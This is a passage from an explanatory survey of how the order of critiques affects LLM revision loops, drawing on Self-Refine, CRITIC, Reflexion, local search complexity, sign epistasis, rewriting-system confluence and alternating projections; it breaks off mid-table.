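# Order Effects and Path Dependence When Language Models Revise Toward Feedback

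## How revision loops work and where order enters

A revision loop uses a language model to improve a text or computer program over several passes. A critic identifies faults in an initial draft, a reviser rewrites the draft in response, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The critic may be a person, a program or a model. The reviser is normally a language model, often the one that wrote the draft. When a draft has several faults, the critiques have to come in some order, and that order may affect the final draft.

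Such loops are now a commercial feature. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a loop in which the developer writes a rubric and a grader checks the agent's work against it. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can see at one time) so that the agent's implementation choices don't influence it. The agent then receives the grader's breakdown of passed and failed criteria for its next revision. In a worked example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a writer model drafts a research brief with citations, the grader opens every link and checks every quotation, and the writer revises the brief until it passes.

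### The loop step by step

The practice took its present form in three papers from 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model answers a request, writes feedback on its answer, and then uses the feedback to rewrite it. The instructions ask for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. In one example, a short program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model criticizes the loop as slow and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2, which it uses in the next draft. Across seven tasks, with models up to GPT-4, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. It did almost nothing for mathematics, where in 94% of cases one model's feedback was that everything looked good.

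*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) moves part of the criticism outside the model. A search engine checks factual claims, an interpreter runs the code, and the model writes its critique using the results. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser version of the loop. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score into a written lesson. The actor then uses the lesson to try the task again, so each round passes on a lesson instead of a draft, as in the other two methods.

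Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write a single revision in a form general enough for most of these systems:

y(t+1) ~ π( · | x, y(t), v(t), h(t) )

Here x is the task, including its requirements. The draft after t revisions is y(t), so y(0) is the initial draft and y(t+1) is the next one. The critique of the current draft is v(t). In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a program produces this critique by listing every requirement the draft still fails. The history h(t) contains any earlier drafts and critiques still available to the reviser. The reviser's policy, π, assigns a probability to each text the model could write next, given everything to the right of the bar. The dot stands for that text, and ~ means "drawn from". The policy depends on the model's configuration as well as the model itself, so the same model with other sampling settings or another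 prompt format counts as a different reviser.

The model samples the next draft, so identical inputs can lead to different revisions. The critique is often sampled too. *Self-Refine* and its successors fit a scheme that *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) writes as c ~ p(c | x₀, R), where c is the critique, x₀ the draft and R a rubric. Because the critique depends on the draft, a revision in the first round changes the critic's input in the second and may change the critique.

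Systems differ most in what they put into h(t). Madaan and colleagues append every earlier draft and every piece of feedback to the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. *A-ProS* (2026), a loop for programming problems with GPT-4 or GPT-5 as the reviser, does the same. After two failed attempts, the prompt for the third contains both programs, both error reports and both sets of debugging hints. In Gou and colleagues' algorithm, h(t) is empty, so the reviser works only from the task, the current draft and the current critique. Shinn and colleagues keep a short memory, usually of one to three lessons.

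Stopping rules vary too. *A-ProS* stops when the judging system accepts the program or after four attempts, and Jiang and colleagues allow eight revisions. For factual questions, Gou and colleagues allow three rounds of correction but stop early if the answer stays the same for two rounds running. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark for revision, includes one setting where the model gets no feedback and must decide when to stop, and another where it gets the checklist items its last answer failed. The stopping rule matters for order because a loop that stops early can leave the draft in whatever state the most recent critique produced.

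### Four things that can come in a different order

In the simplest case, a user lists five critiques in one message, and the reviser reads them from top to bottom and writes one new draft. Position in a prompt can have a very large influence. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) reports a test in which experimenters appended two clues, one correct and one wrong, to the reasoning of four models that handle images as well as text. Average accuracy was 20.9% when the wrong clue came last and 82.8% when the correct clue came last, and rewording the clues barely changed either figure. But those clues contradicted each other and the models were answering questions, so the result is a poor guide to how a model handles five compatible requests about an essay. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports, by contrast, that a reordering that preserved the problem's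 meaning had no measurable effect on any of four models, in either of two domains, beyond the noise between repeated runs.

Critiques can also take effect in successive rounds, with the reviser addressing one critique per draft. Each later revision starts from a draft that lacks what earlier revisions deleted, and it can delete what they added. Most people mean this kind of ordering when they ask whether the order of feedback matters, but it has the least direct evidence. Few researchers have applied the same critiques to the same draft in different orders, so much of what follows relies on experiments that reorder something related, such as clues or candidate answers.

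A designer may instead choose the order in which different kinds of critic give feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, distinguishes critiques that come from the model itself, external tools, other models, memories of past episodes and parallel lines of search. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) schedules critics for reasoning problems, with a separate critic for each type of error. The reviser acts on feedback from "eager" critics at once, before the next critic reads the draft, and receives feedback from "lazy" critics in one bundle at the end of the round. When the model solves mathematics problems by writing a program, the critics of syntax and variable names are eager, while those that look for redundancy, missing steps and lapses of common sense are lazy.

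This schedule avoids conflicts between critiques. If one critic wants a variable renamed and another refers to that variable by its old name, a reviser that handles both together may produce a program that does not run. Nathani and colleagues also found that when a single prompt told a critic model to look for many types of error, its feedback was good for the first few types and much worse for the rest. The order of that list can therefore determine which errors the critic points out.

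Lastly, order can enter through when information arrives. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting. One turn later the user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, and the assistant adds root causes to a text that still reads like a board paper. The researchers tested for this effect with writing, planning and coding tasks, using versions that gave equivalent information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 55.4% of cases when the clarification came first and in 45.7% when the ambiguous request came first. They treat the gap as only an initial sign of path dependence, since a general tendency to favour recent text could explain part of it.

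### A 110-word draft and two critiques

For example, a reviser might receive two critiques of a 110-word notice about a medicine and handle one per round. One critique is "add the missing caveat", which needs 15 words, and the other is "cut to 100 words".

| Order | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat, then cut | 110 words | 125 words | 100 words | The cut may remove the caveat |
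| Cut, then caveat | 110 words | 100 words | 115 words | The notice breaks the limit |

The two requests are compatible, since a writer who saw both at once could trim the old text to 85 words and use the remaining 15 for the caveat. Problems arise when a reviser satisfies each request alone without protecting the other. Real revisers are also less exact. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B, an open model, could delete more words than the feedback requested and add fewer.

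An *order effect* is a change in the distribution of final drafts caused by applying the same critiques to the same initial draft in a different order. The definition refers to a distribution because the model samples each revision, so repeating the same procedure can produce different drafts. Suppose someone runs the caveat-then-cut order a hundred times and the caveat survives in sixty of the final notices. The differences among those hundred notices are *run-to-run variation*, since the procedure, including the order, was the same each time. The order effect is the difference between that set of notices and a second hundred from the cut-then-caveat order. One run of each order isn't enough to distinguish an order effect from run-to-run variation, and a later section covers the statistical tests that can.

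A model's output can vary between runs even when the user turns randomness off. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of five models, each run ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with the sampling temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the outputs were identical, which suggests that the variation comes partly from how providers serve the models. Agreement between runs also fell as outputs grew longer. Drafts are usually longer than answers to multiple-choice questions, so the baseline variation in a revision loop is probably larger than these figures show.

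*History dependence* is a narrower term for the effect of earlier dialogue that is still in the reviser's prompt. Suppose two revisers get the same 125-word notice and the same critique, "cut to 100 words". One also has the earlier request for a caveat in its prompt and keeps the caveat, while the other has no such request and deletes the caveat as padding. Since the draft and critique are the same, the difference comes from h(t). Jiang and colleagues test for history dependence directly by copying a loop at a given point, deleting the earlier dialogue from one copy and comparing what follows. An order effect can occur without history dependence. With an empty history, the two orders in the table still end at 100 and 115 words, because the first revision changes the draft that the second one starts from.

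*Path dependence* is the broadest term. It means that the outcome depends on the route taken as well as on the task and the information finally available. It covers order effects and history dependence, and also cases in which the critiques themselves diverge. For example, a critic who reads the 125-word notice may complain of a clumsy sentence that the 100-word version no longer contains. The critiques in the two loops then differ, so this is path dependence but not an order effect, because the definition of an order effect holds the set of critiques fixed.

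In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) draws a related distinction between social processes in which the order of past events matters and those in which only the set of events matters. He coined the term "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") for the second kind. He illustrates it with an urn holding one maroon ball and one brown. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws can tilt the urn permanently, but the chance of drawing maroon next depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn holds. Three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave the urn in the same state as a brown followed by three maroons. The result of a revision loop could likewise depend on which critiques arrived and not on their order. Page uses "history dependence" for all processes in which past events matter, a broader sense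 than the one above.

He also distinguishes the outcome in one period from the long-run distribution a process settles into. Suppose the critic of the medicine notice rechecks both requirements after every round. The 115-word notice then goes back for another cut. If the caveat survives, the loop ends with a 100-word notice that includes it. If the cut removes the caveat, the critic asks for it again, the notice returns to 115 words, and the loop can repeat indefinitely. The 100-word notice without a caveat is a local optimum for a reviser that makes one change at a time, since adding the caveat fixes one requirement and breaks the other. So the difference between the two orders may be temporary or lasting, depending on the stopping rule and on whether the reviser finds the version with 85 words of other text and a 15-word caveat.

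Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on a very similar problem. Each text had to have an exact word count and contain three to five required words or phrases. After at most eight revisions, success ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their checker reports all remaining faults at once, so the experiment does not measure an order effect. But the results suggest that conflicts as simple as the one in the table should be far harder for small models than for the strongest recent ones, at least where a program can report exactly what is wrong.

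### What counts as the same outcome

Whether two orders lead to "the same" result depends on how we compare the drafts. The strictest comparison is whether the texts match character by character. A looser one is whether both drafts meet the same requirements, which for the notice means including the caveat and staying within 100 words. A third is whether a competent reader would judge them equally good. Identical texts match on all three, but drafts can match on one of the looser comparisons and differ on the others. Two notices might both contain the caveat and exactly 100 words, but only one keeps the dosage example. Order has then changed the text, and perhaps the quality, without changing which requirements are met. A reader might also find the 115-word notice as good as the 100-word one, although it breaks the limit.

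A model can give the same answer across runs while its wording varies. On questions about humorous misspellings of film and band names, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but did not produce the same text in all ten runs for any of them. An experimenter who compared final drafts by exact wording would find differences between any two orders, but also between two runs of the same order.

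The order of disclosure can also change overall success while barely changing the share of explicit constraints satisfied. Lin and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first, but satisfied 74.2% and 74.1% of explicit constraints, respectively. Scoring only the constraints would have missed the effect of order. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, constraint satisfaction fell as well, from 75.7% to 71.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged success in both cases.

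A revision may improve one aspect of quality and worsen another, as Madaan and colleagues noticed when their loop generated acronyms. They had the model score each aspect separately and used the scores to choose which draft to keep. Under such a rule, the final output may be an earlier draft, so an order effect on the last draft may not reach the user.

Averages can also hide an effect of order when gains on some problems partly offset losses on others. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a judge model that chooses among candidate answers to 200 problems. One candidate is the original answer, which normally comes first in the list. Shuffling the list raised the rate at which the judge replaced a wrong original with a right answer from 0.255 to 0.349, and the rate at which it replaced a right original with a wrong answer from 0.017 to 0.084. These rates imply that the judge corrected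 roughly five more wrong answers and discarded roughly ten more right ones. Overall accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.770, a net loss of five problems, which is small relative to the sampling variation in a set of 200.

The order of critiques is only one feature of how feedback is presented to a model. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation across seven models, keeps the core critique constant and varies its tone, format and amount of supporting detail. Feedback with little detail damaged translations less than feedback with a lot. If a comparison of two orders also rewords or lengthens the critiques, researchers could mistake the effect of those changes for an effect of order.

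## How the order of improvements selects a local optimum

The 100-word medicine notice without its caveat is a local optimum. Any single change makes it worse, although a better notice exists. Computer scientists have studied local optima since the 1950s as part of *local search*, a family of methods that improve a solution by small steps.

A local search needs an *objective*, which gives every possible solution a value, and a *neighbourhood*, which lists the solutions that one permitted change can reach. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In one classic neighbourhood, two round trips are neighbours if they differ in just two legs. The search makes *improving moves*, each to a neighbour with a better value, until none remains, and the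 solution where it stops is a local optimum. For a draft, the objective could be a rubric score, and the neighbours could be the drafts that address one more critique or undo one earlier change.

The *basin of attraction* of a local optimum is the set of starting solutions from which the search ends there. If a fixed rule determines each move, every starting solution belongs to exactly one basin. Without such a rule, sequences of improving moves may lead from one starting solution to several optima, and the order of the moves determines which one the search reaches.

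### Taking the first improvement or the best one

Two common rules are *first improvement*, which takes the first better neighbour it finds, and *best improvement*, which checks all the neighbours and takes the best. In a revision loop, first improvement roughly corresponds to addressing critiques as they arrive, and best improvement to addressing the most damaging fault first.

Best improvement doesn't always give better results than first improvement. *First vs. best improvement* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2006) compared the rules on the travelling salesman problem and found that the better choice depends on the starting tour. Best improvement gave worse results on average from random tours, but it gave better results and was faster from tours built by a simple greedy method, such as always going to the nearest unvisited city. Hansen and Mladenović explain that an exchange that adds two short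 legs leaves a tour that is hard to improve further, because short legs are hard to remove. An exchange that adds one very short leg and one fairly long one gains less at first, but a later move can easily remove the long leg.

Many researchers then applied this finding to other problems without testing it. Aloise, Moine and colleagues (2024), in *First-improvement or best-improvement?*, ran about two million local searches to check it. They also objected to the 2006 study's measure, which divides the difference in cost between the two rules by the cost under first improvement. In their example, first improvement ends at costs of 5, 3, 4, 3 and 3 from five starts, and best improvement ends at 4, 3, 4, 5 and 2. Both total 18, but the 2006 measure favours first improvement by 2.7% on average, while dividing by best improvement's cost favours best improvement by 7%.

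With a neutral measure, the 2006 finding held for the travelling salesman problem. First improvement did better in 92% of the statistical tests from random starts, and best improvement did better in all of them from greedy starts. The pattern was the same for a problem about satisfying logical clauses, but not for two other tasks. First improvement did better more often from both kinds of start in grouping data points into clusters. Best improvement did better more often from both in scheduling jobs on a machine.

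A model's initial draft is more like a greedy start than a random one, and best improvement did better from greedy starts in three of the four problems, though only narrowly in scheduling. This weakly supports fixing the worst fault first, but best improvement also requires more evaluations. In *Heuristics for the Worst Optimal Value of Interval Transportation Problems* (2026), best improvement examined all 39 neighbours at every step, while first improvement examined about 12 and still found the better solution on every instance. A revision loop that strictly followed best improvement would have to write and score a trial revision for every open critique in every round.

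### Two changes that clash

Suppose a report opens slowly and two critiques each propose a remedy. Change 1 puts the main finding in the first sentence, and change 2 opens with an anecdote. Let 00 stand for the initial draft, 10 for the draft with only change 1, 01 for the draft with only change 2, and 11 for the draft with both. A judge gives them these scores:

f(00) = 0, f(10) = 2, f(01) = 3, f(11) = 1

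Either remedy helps, but together they crowd the opening.

A loop that tries change 1 first raises the score from 0 to 2. Adding change 2 would then lower the score to 1, and removing change 1 would lower it to 0, so the loop stops at draft 10. A loop that tries change 2 first raises the score from 0 to 3. Adding change 1 would then lower it to 1, and removing change 2 would lower it to 0, so this loop stops at draft 01. Both drafts are local optima, and under first improvement, the order of the critiques determines which one the loop reaches. Best improvement compares the two scores before choosing a change, so it always picks change 2 and ends at 01.

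The result changes if the values are additive, so that f(11) = 5. Change 1 then adds 2 points and change 2 adds 3, whether or not the other is in place, so both orders end at 11. The values don't need to be exactly additive. If f(11) were 4, each change would still help once the other was in place, though by less, so both orders would still end at 11.

Whether the loop can undo a change matters in the intermediate case where f(11) = 2.5. A loop that starts with change 1 then adds change 2, which raises the score from 2 to 2.5. Removing change 1 would raise it to 3, but only a loop that can undo changes can take that step.

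| Value of f(11) | Change 1 first | Change 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops at 10, score 2 | Stops at 01, score 3 |
| 2.5 | Reaches 11, undoes change 1, stops at 01, score 3 | Stops at 01, score 3 |
| 5 | Stops at 11, score 5 | Stops at 11, score 5 |

In the middle row, order affects only the length of the path if a critic eventually suggests removing the main finding from the first sentence. If critics only ask for additions, the loop stops at 2.5 in one order and at 3 in the other.

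Evolutionary biologists have a name for the condition that separates the first row from the others. They picture fitness as height on a landscape, across which a population moves by single mutations, and they call local optima peaks. *Epistasis* means that the effect of one mutation depends on another. In *sign epistasis*, a mutation that helps in one setting does harm in another, as change 1 does in the middle row. In *reciprocal sign epistasis*, each of the two mutations reverses the effect of the other. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, give an exact definition, which for the two changes here becomes:

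max( f(00), f(11) ) < min( f(10), f(01) )

Each draft with one change must be better than the draft with no changes and the draft with two. This condition holds in the first row, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, but fails in the middle row, where the left side is 2.5.

Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that every landscape with more than one peak contains such a pair. Their proof connects two peaks by the path of single mutations whose lowest point is as high as possible. The mutation leading to that point lowers fitness, and the next one raises it. Making these two mutations in the opposite order would bypass the low point. If the bypass were higher, it would give a better path than the one chosen, so it must be low too, and the four genotypes form a square that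 satisfies the condition. Saona and colleagues proved that a landscape with p peaks contains at least p − 1 such squares, assuming that each mutation is either present or absent and that no two neighbours have equal fitness.

In revision, there is therefore only one peak if no two changes clash in this way in any version of the draft. Every improving path then ends at that peak, as long as the loop can undo changes and continues until no change improves the draft.

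A clash between two changes does not guarantee a second peak. Suppose a third change adds a summary box above the report, which gives the main finding a place of its own. With the box, a draft scores 4 if it has neither of the other changes, 5 with change 1, 6 with change 2 and 7 with both. Changes 1 and 2 still clash in drafts without the box, but every improving path ends at the draft with all three changes. Testing how two critiques interact on the initial draft can therefore suggest a trap that a third critique would remove. It can also miss a clash that only appears after other changes.

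### Long paths and unpredictable ends

With two optional changes, a reader can list all four drafts. With thirty there are about a billion, and the cost of the search becomes a question in itself. Johnson and colleagues defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial-time local search. A problem belongs to PLS if three tasks each take polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input:

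- produce a starting solution
- check whether a proposed solution is valid and calculate its value
- find a better neighbour of a solution, or establish that it has none

Each step therefore takes little computation, and the search must end because the number of solutions is finite. But the definition does not limit the number of steps. Some problems in PLS are *complete*, meaning that a fast way to find a local optimum for one of them would give a fast way for every problem in the class. The first example was FLIP, where the task is to change the input bits of a logic circuit one at a time until no single change lowers the output, read as a binary number.

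The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables, whatever rule picks the moves. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) constructs a family of problems with 2n + 1 variables in a line, where each variable takes one of five values and interacts only with its neighbors. From a particular start, every sequence of improving moves has exactly 2^(n+3) − 7 steps. With 21 variables that is 8,185 steps, and with 41 it is more than eight million. Other algorithms solve the same problems quickly, so the difficulty comes from local search itself.

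Order does not matter in this construction because each step has only one improving move. The stopping point does matter, since a loop limited to eight revisions, like that of Jiang and colleagues, would end far from the optimum. The conditions are also narrow, because with two values per variable instead of five, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of variables. However, Heimann and colleagues cite another construction in which two values are enough for faster growth once constraints can join three variables.

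Most revision loops probably avoid this problem because their objectives have few possible values. Johnson and colleagues point out that the search is fast whenever the objective has only polynomially many possible values. A rubric of 20 equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria has 21 possible scores, so no path of strict improvements is longer than 20 revisions.

Predicting which local optimum a search will reach from a given start can be hard even when finding some local optimum is trivial. Johnson and colleagues show this with an example in which the solutions are the numbers from 2^n − 1 down to 0. Each number encodes one way of setting the n variables of a logical formula to true or false, and its only neighbour is the next number down. A number scores 0 if its setting makes the formula true, and otherwise its score is the number itself. A search for the lowest score starts at the top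 and counts down until it finds a setting that makes the formula true or reaches the number 0. If the all-false setting, encoded by 0, does not make the formula true, the search reaches 0 exactly when no setting does. Predicting the endpoint would therefore decide whether any setting makes the formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. Finding some local optimum is trivial because the number 0 is always one.

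*PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) reports that the prediction problem for FLIP is PSPACE-complete under best improvement, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

These are worst-case results about problems of growing size. Five critiques have only 120 possible orders, and an experimenter with a quick and reliable score could try them all. But under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the results rule out a general shortcut, so one may have to run a long series of revisions to learn where it ends.

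### How closely a revision loop resembles local search

The theory assumes that the objective stays fixed, that each move is small, and that the search rejects moves that make things worse. A revision loop may break any of these assumptions.

Much of the evidence on the objective comes from prompt optimisation, where the draft is a set of instructions for another model. Experimenters can score each version by counting how many questions that model answers correctly with it. "Textual gradient" methods ask a model to criticise the answers, turn the criticism into advice about the prompt, and rewrite the prompt. The advice is called a gradient by analogy with the direction in which a numerical function rises fastest.

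Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether a critic's advice works like a gradient by giving the critic wrong answers labelled as correct. If it does, the false labels should have misdirected the advice. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of them. They think most of the gain probably came from general advice about format and method, which doesn't depend on any particular answer. The main comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

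In one of their case studies, a false critique raised the score. The critique stated that a logic puzzle had a definite answer when it had none. The next version of the prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" too early. Accuracy rose because "unknown" was seldom the right answer in that set of puzzles, which was unrelated to the fault named in the critique.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) found in *Feedback Descent* that the content of critiques can matter a great deal. In their method, a model sees the best draft so far and all past feedback, then proposes a new version. An evaluator compares the two and explains its choice. The new version replaces the old one only if the evaluator prefers it, but the explanation stays in the history either way.

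They used this method to design molecules for six protein targets, with a score that combined predicted binding strength and a measure of drug-likeness. The average score was 9.91 with real explanations and 8.17 when the model learned only which molecule was better. When they shuffled the explanations among molecules, the average fell to 7.81, below the 8.13 of a version with no feedback. Here a program computed the score and the feedback included measured chemical properties, so the critiques had a fixed objective to describe.

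When the evaluator is a model, the objective is less stable. Lee and colleagues had a model judge each pair of drawings in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed. A loop without that precaution could accept a drawing just because of its position in the comparison. Lee and colleagues also treat the gradient as a loose analogy, since feedback is approximate and sometimes contradictory.

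The size of edits varies with the model and the task. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models improve solutions to 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 hard combinatorial problems. One of the combinatorial problems is to find a closed route through a network that visits each point once. A person would repair the broken link in a faulty route, but the models often discarded the whole route and wrote a new one. A model that rewrites this freely need not get stuck at a local optimum for small edits. Its earlier revisions also matter less, because little of the previous draft survives. Consistent with this, after 20 steps GPT-4o did better with access to its earlier attempts than without it on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks, but on only 4 of the 10 combinatorial problems.

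That study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be better at local repairs. However, Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models may take larger steps in prompt optimisation, because they write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt, whereas earlier models may have made more gradual changes.

Many loops pass on the latest draft even when the last edit made it worse. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt whose accuracy rose to 88.9% with repeated revision but had fallen to 73.2% after 12 steps, when the prompt was more than a thousand tokens long. Each revision had added rules for difficult cases, and these rules lowered accuracy on easy ones. They add a gate that accepts a new prompt only if its gain on difficult examples outweighs a penalty for any losses on examples that the original prompt handled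 correctly. Removing the gate lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 92.2% on an object-counting task and by about two points on two other benchmarks.

Rejecting worse prompts may not help on its own. On one set of logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found no significant gain from doing so when the loop generated one candidate per step, but choosing among five candidates did help.

A gate that prevents regressions by refusing bad changes can create an order effect where there was none. In the four-value example, a loop that always makes both changes ends at 11 in either order, with a score of 1. A loop that refuses bad changes scores 2 or 3 depending on the order, which is better in both cases. A loop that accepts every change can also have an order effect, as in the medicine notice, where the two orders ended at 100 and 115 words.

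### Restarts, several candidates and annealing

The simplest remedy for a bad local optimum is to run the search again. Johnson and colleagues describe the usual practice as starting from as many random solutions as the budget allows and keeping the best result. In the two-change example, a loop that picks the order at random is equally likely to end with a score of 2 or 3. The best of five runs scores 3 with a probability of 31 in 32, or about 97%. This works only if the final scores are reliable and the runs differ, since five runs that all begin with change 1 all end at 2.

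A loop can instead keep several drafts at once. If it keeps both 10 and 01 after the first round, it returns the draft with a score of 3 every time. But the drafts have to come from different critiques. Five rewrites that all put the main finding first are five versions of 10, and choosing the best of them does not help the loop reach 01. In larger problems, a loop that keeps only a few drafts may drop a weak one that would have led to the best result.

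*Simulated annealing* lets a single search escape a local optimum. It always accepts improvements, and it accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the search. To get from 10 to 01, the search can first add change 2, which lowers the score by one point, and then remove change 1. It accepts that first step 37% of the time at T = 1 but only 0.7% at T = 0.2.

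At a constant temperature, a long search that proposes each of the two changes equally often visits every draft in proportion to e^(f/T). At T = 1 it spends 64% of its time at 01 and 24% at 10. At T = 0.5 the shares are 86% and 12%. These figures do not depend on which change came first. Slow cooling therefore erases the effect of order, while fast cooling can leave the search stuck wherever its early moves took it. To copy this method, a revision loop would need a numerical score, the ability to undo changes, and many more revisions than the handful most loops allow.

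A language model's sampling temperature controls how random its choice of words is, not whether the loop keeps a worse draft. Li and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 0.2 cut GPT-4o's share of invalid solutions on the combinatorial problems from 28% to 18%, perhaps because the model stopped repeating the same faulty pattern. On the machine-learning tasks, however, raising it to 0.8 removed the advantage GPT-4o gained from seeing its earlier attempts.

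## When order makes no difference

Some sets of critiques lead to the same final draft in any order. Others lead to different drafts depending on the order, but all of those drafts meet the requirements. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out conditions for both cases, mostly for systems far more predictable than a language model.

### Revisions that commute

The strictest condition is that the revisions *commute*, which means that two revisions give the same result whichever comes first. If A and B are revisions and y is the draft, then

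B(A(y)) = A(B(y))

Correcting a date in the second paragraph and a misspelt name in the fifth normally gives the same result in either order, because neither edit changes text that the other depends on. Order does matter for "add the missing caveat" and "cut to 100 words" in the medicine notice, because every sentence counts toward the word limit.

If every pair of critiques commutes in every draft, all orders give the same result, because swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other. If only some pairs commute, the orders fall into groups that mathematicians call traces, which Jerrum (2021) describes in *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling*. Two orders belong to the same trace if swapping adjacent commuting critiques turns one into the other. With five critiques, if only one pair fails to commute, the result can depend only on which of those two comes first, so there are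 at most two final drafts. With two such pairs there are at most four, so an experimenter who knew which pairs they were could test four orders instead of 120.

Whether two edits commute also depends on how the editor describes them. *Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026) gives the example of a two-parameter function where one change renames a parameter and the other swaps the two. As text patches, both replace the same line, so a version control system reports a conflict that a person must resolve. As operations on the program ("rename this parameter", "move this parameter one place later"), they commute. The version control system Darcs applies a similar idea to text. It reorders independent patches freely and leaves conflicting ones for the user to resolve (*Current Concepts in Version Control Systems*, 2014).

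Two edits can produce the same text in either order and still contradict each other. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), several copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 write parts of one program at the same time. The shared file uses a data structure that guarantees every copy ends up with the same text, whatever order the edits arrive in. When Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs, some programs still contained duplicate declarations and mismatched types. The reported rates are inconsistent (5–10% overall, but 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones), so the inspection establishes little more than that such conflicts occur. The same can happen in prose. If a model changes "participants" to "patients" in the methods section in response to one critique, and adds a sentence about "participants" to the results in response to another, both orders produce the same inconsistent text.

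### Different routes to one result

Two drafts can differ after one revision and still come together later. Computer scientists study this possibility with *rewriting systems*, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. They use four terms:

- A system is *terminating* if no sequence of rewrites goes on for ever.
- A *normal form* is an expression to which no rule applies.
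- A system is *locally confluent* if, whenever two single rewrites turn one expression into two different ones, further rewrites can bring both to a common expression.
- A system is *confluent* if the same holds after any number of rewrites, not just one.

In a revision loop, a normal form would be a draft that leaves no critique to act on.

With the rules ab→c and bc→d, the first rule turns the string abc into cc, and the second turns it into ad. Neither rule applies to cc or ad, so the first step determines the result. The rules conflict because both use the same b. Adding a third rule, ad→cc, makes the string end at cc by either route. An editor does something similar by deciding in advance to put the main finding ahead of an anecdote when either could be the opening sentence.

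Checking confluence directly would mean comparing every possible pair of routes. By Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent, so only pairs of single steps need checking.

To prove this, suppose that some draft could end at two different normal forms. Because the system terminates, there must be a last such draft, one whose possible successors each lead to only one normal form. The first steps of its two routes produce two drafts, and by local confluence, further rewrites can bring these to a common draft. Any normal form reachable from the common draft is also reachable from both of those drafts, so it must be the one normal form that each leads to. The two normal forms are therefore the same, which contradicts the assumption.

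The lemma fails without termination. Suppose an editor can switch an article between a formal and an informal version any number of times, publish the formal version as a report, or publish the informal one as a blog post. From the formal version, one step leads to the report and another to the informal version, but the editor can still reach the report from the informal version by switching back. The same is true of the blog post when starting from the informal version, so the system is locally confluent. But it isn't confluent, because the article can end up as either a report or a blog post, and neither can be turned into the other.

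A limit on the number of rounds can also make the result depend on order, even when revision is confluent. Two sequences of revisions may need different numbers of rounds to reach their common draft, so a loop could stop before both have reached it.

### Critiques as constraints

Many critiques specify a property the text should have but leave the wording open. Such a critique is a constraint, and a careful reviser would satisfy it with the smallest possible change. The geometric version is *projection*, which moves a point to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint. *A variational approach to the alternating projections method* (2019) traces the method of projecting onto two constraints in turn back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

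Suppose a draft is a point (x, y), the initial draft is (2, 1), and the two constraints are x ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0.

| Order | Start | After the first projection | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 first | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| x + y ≤ 0 first | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

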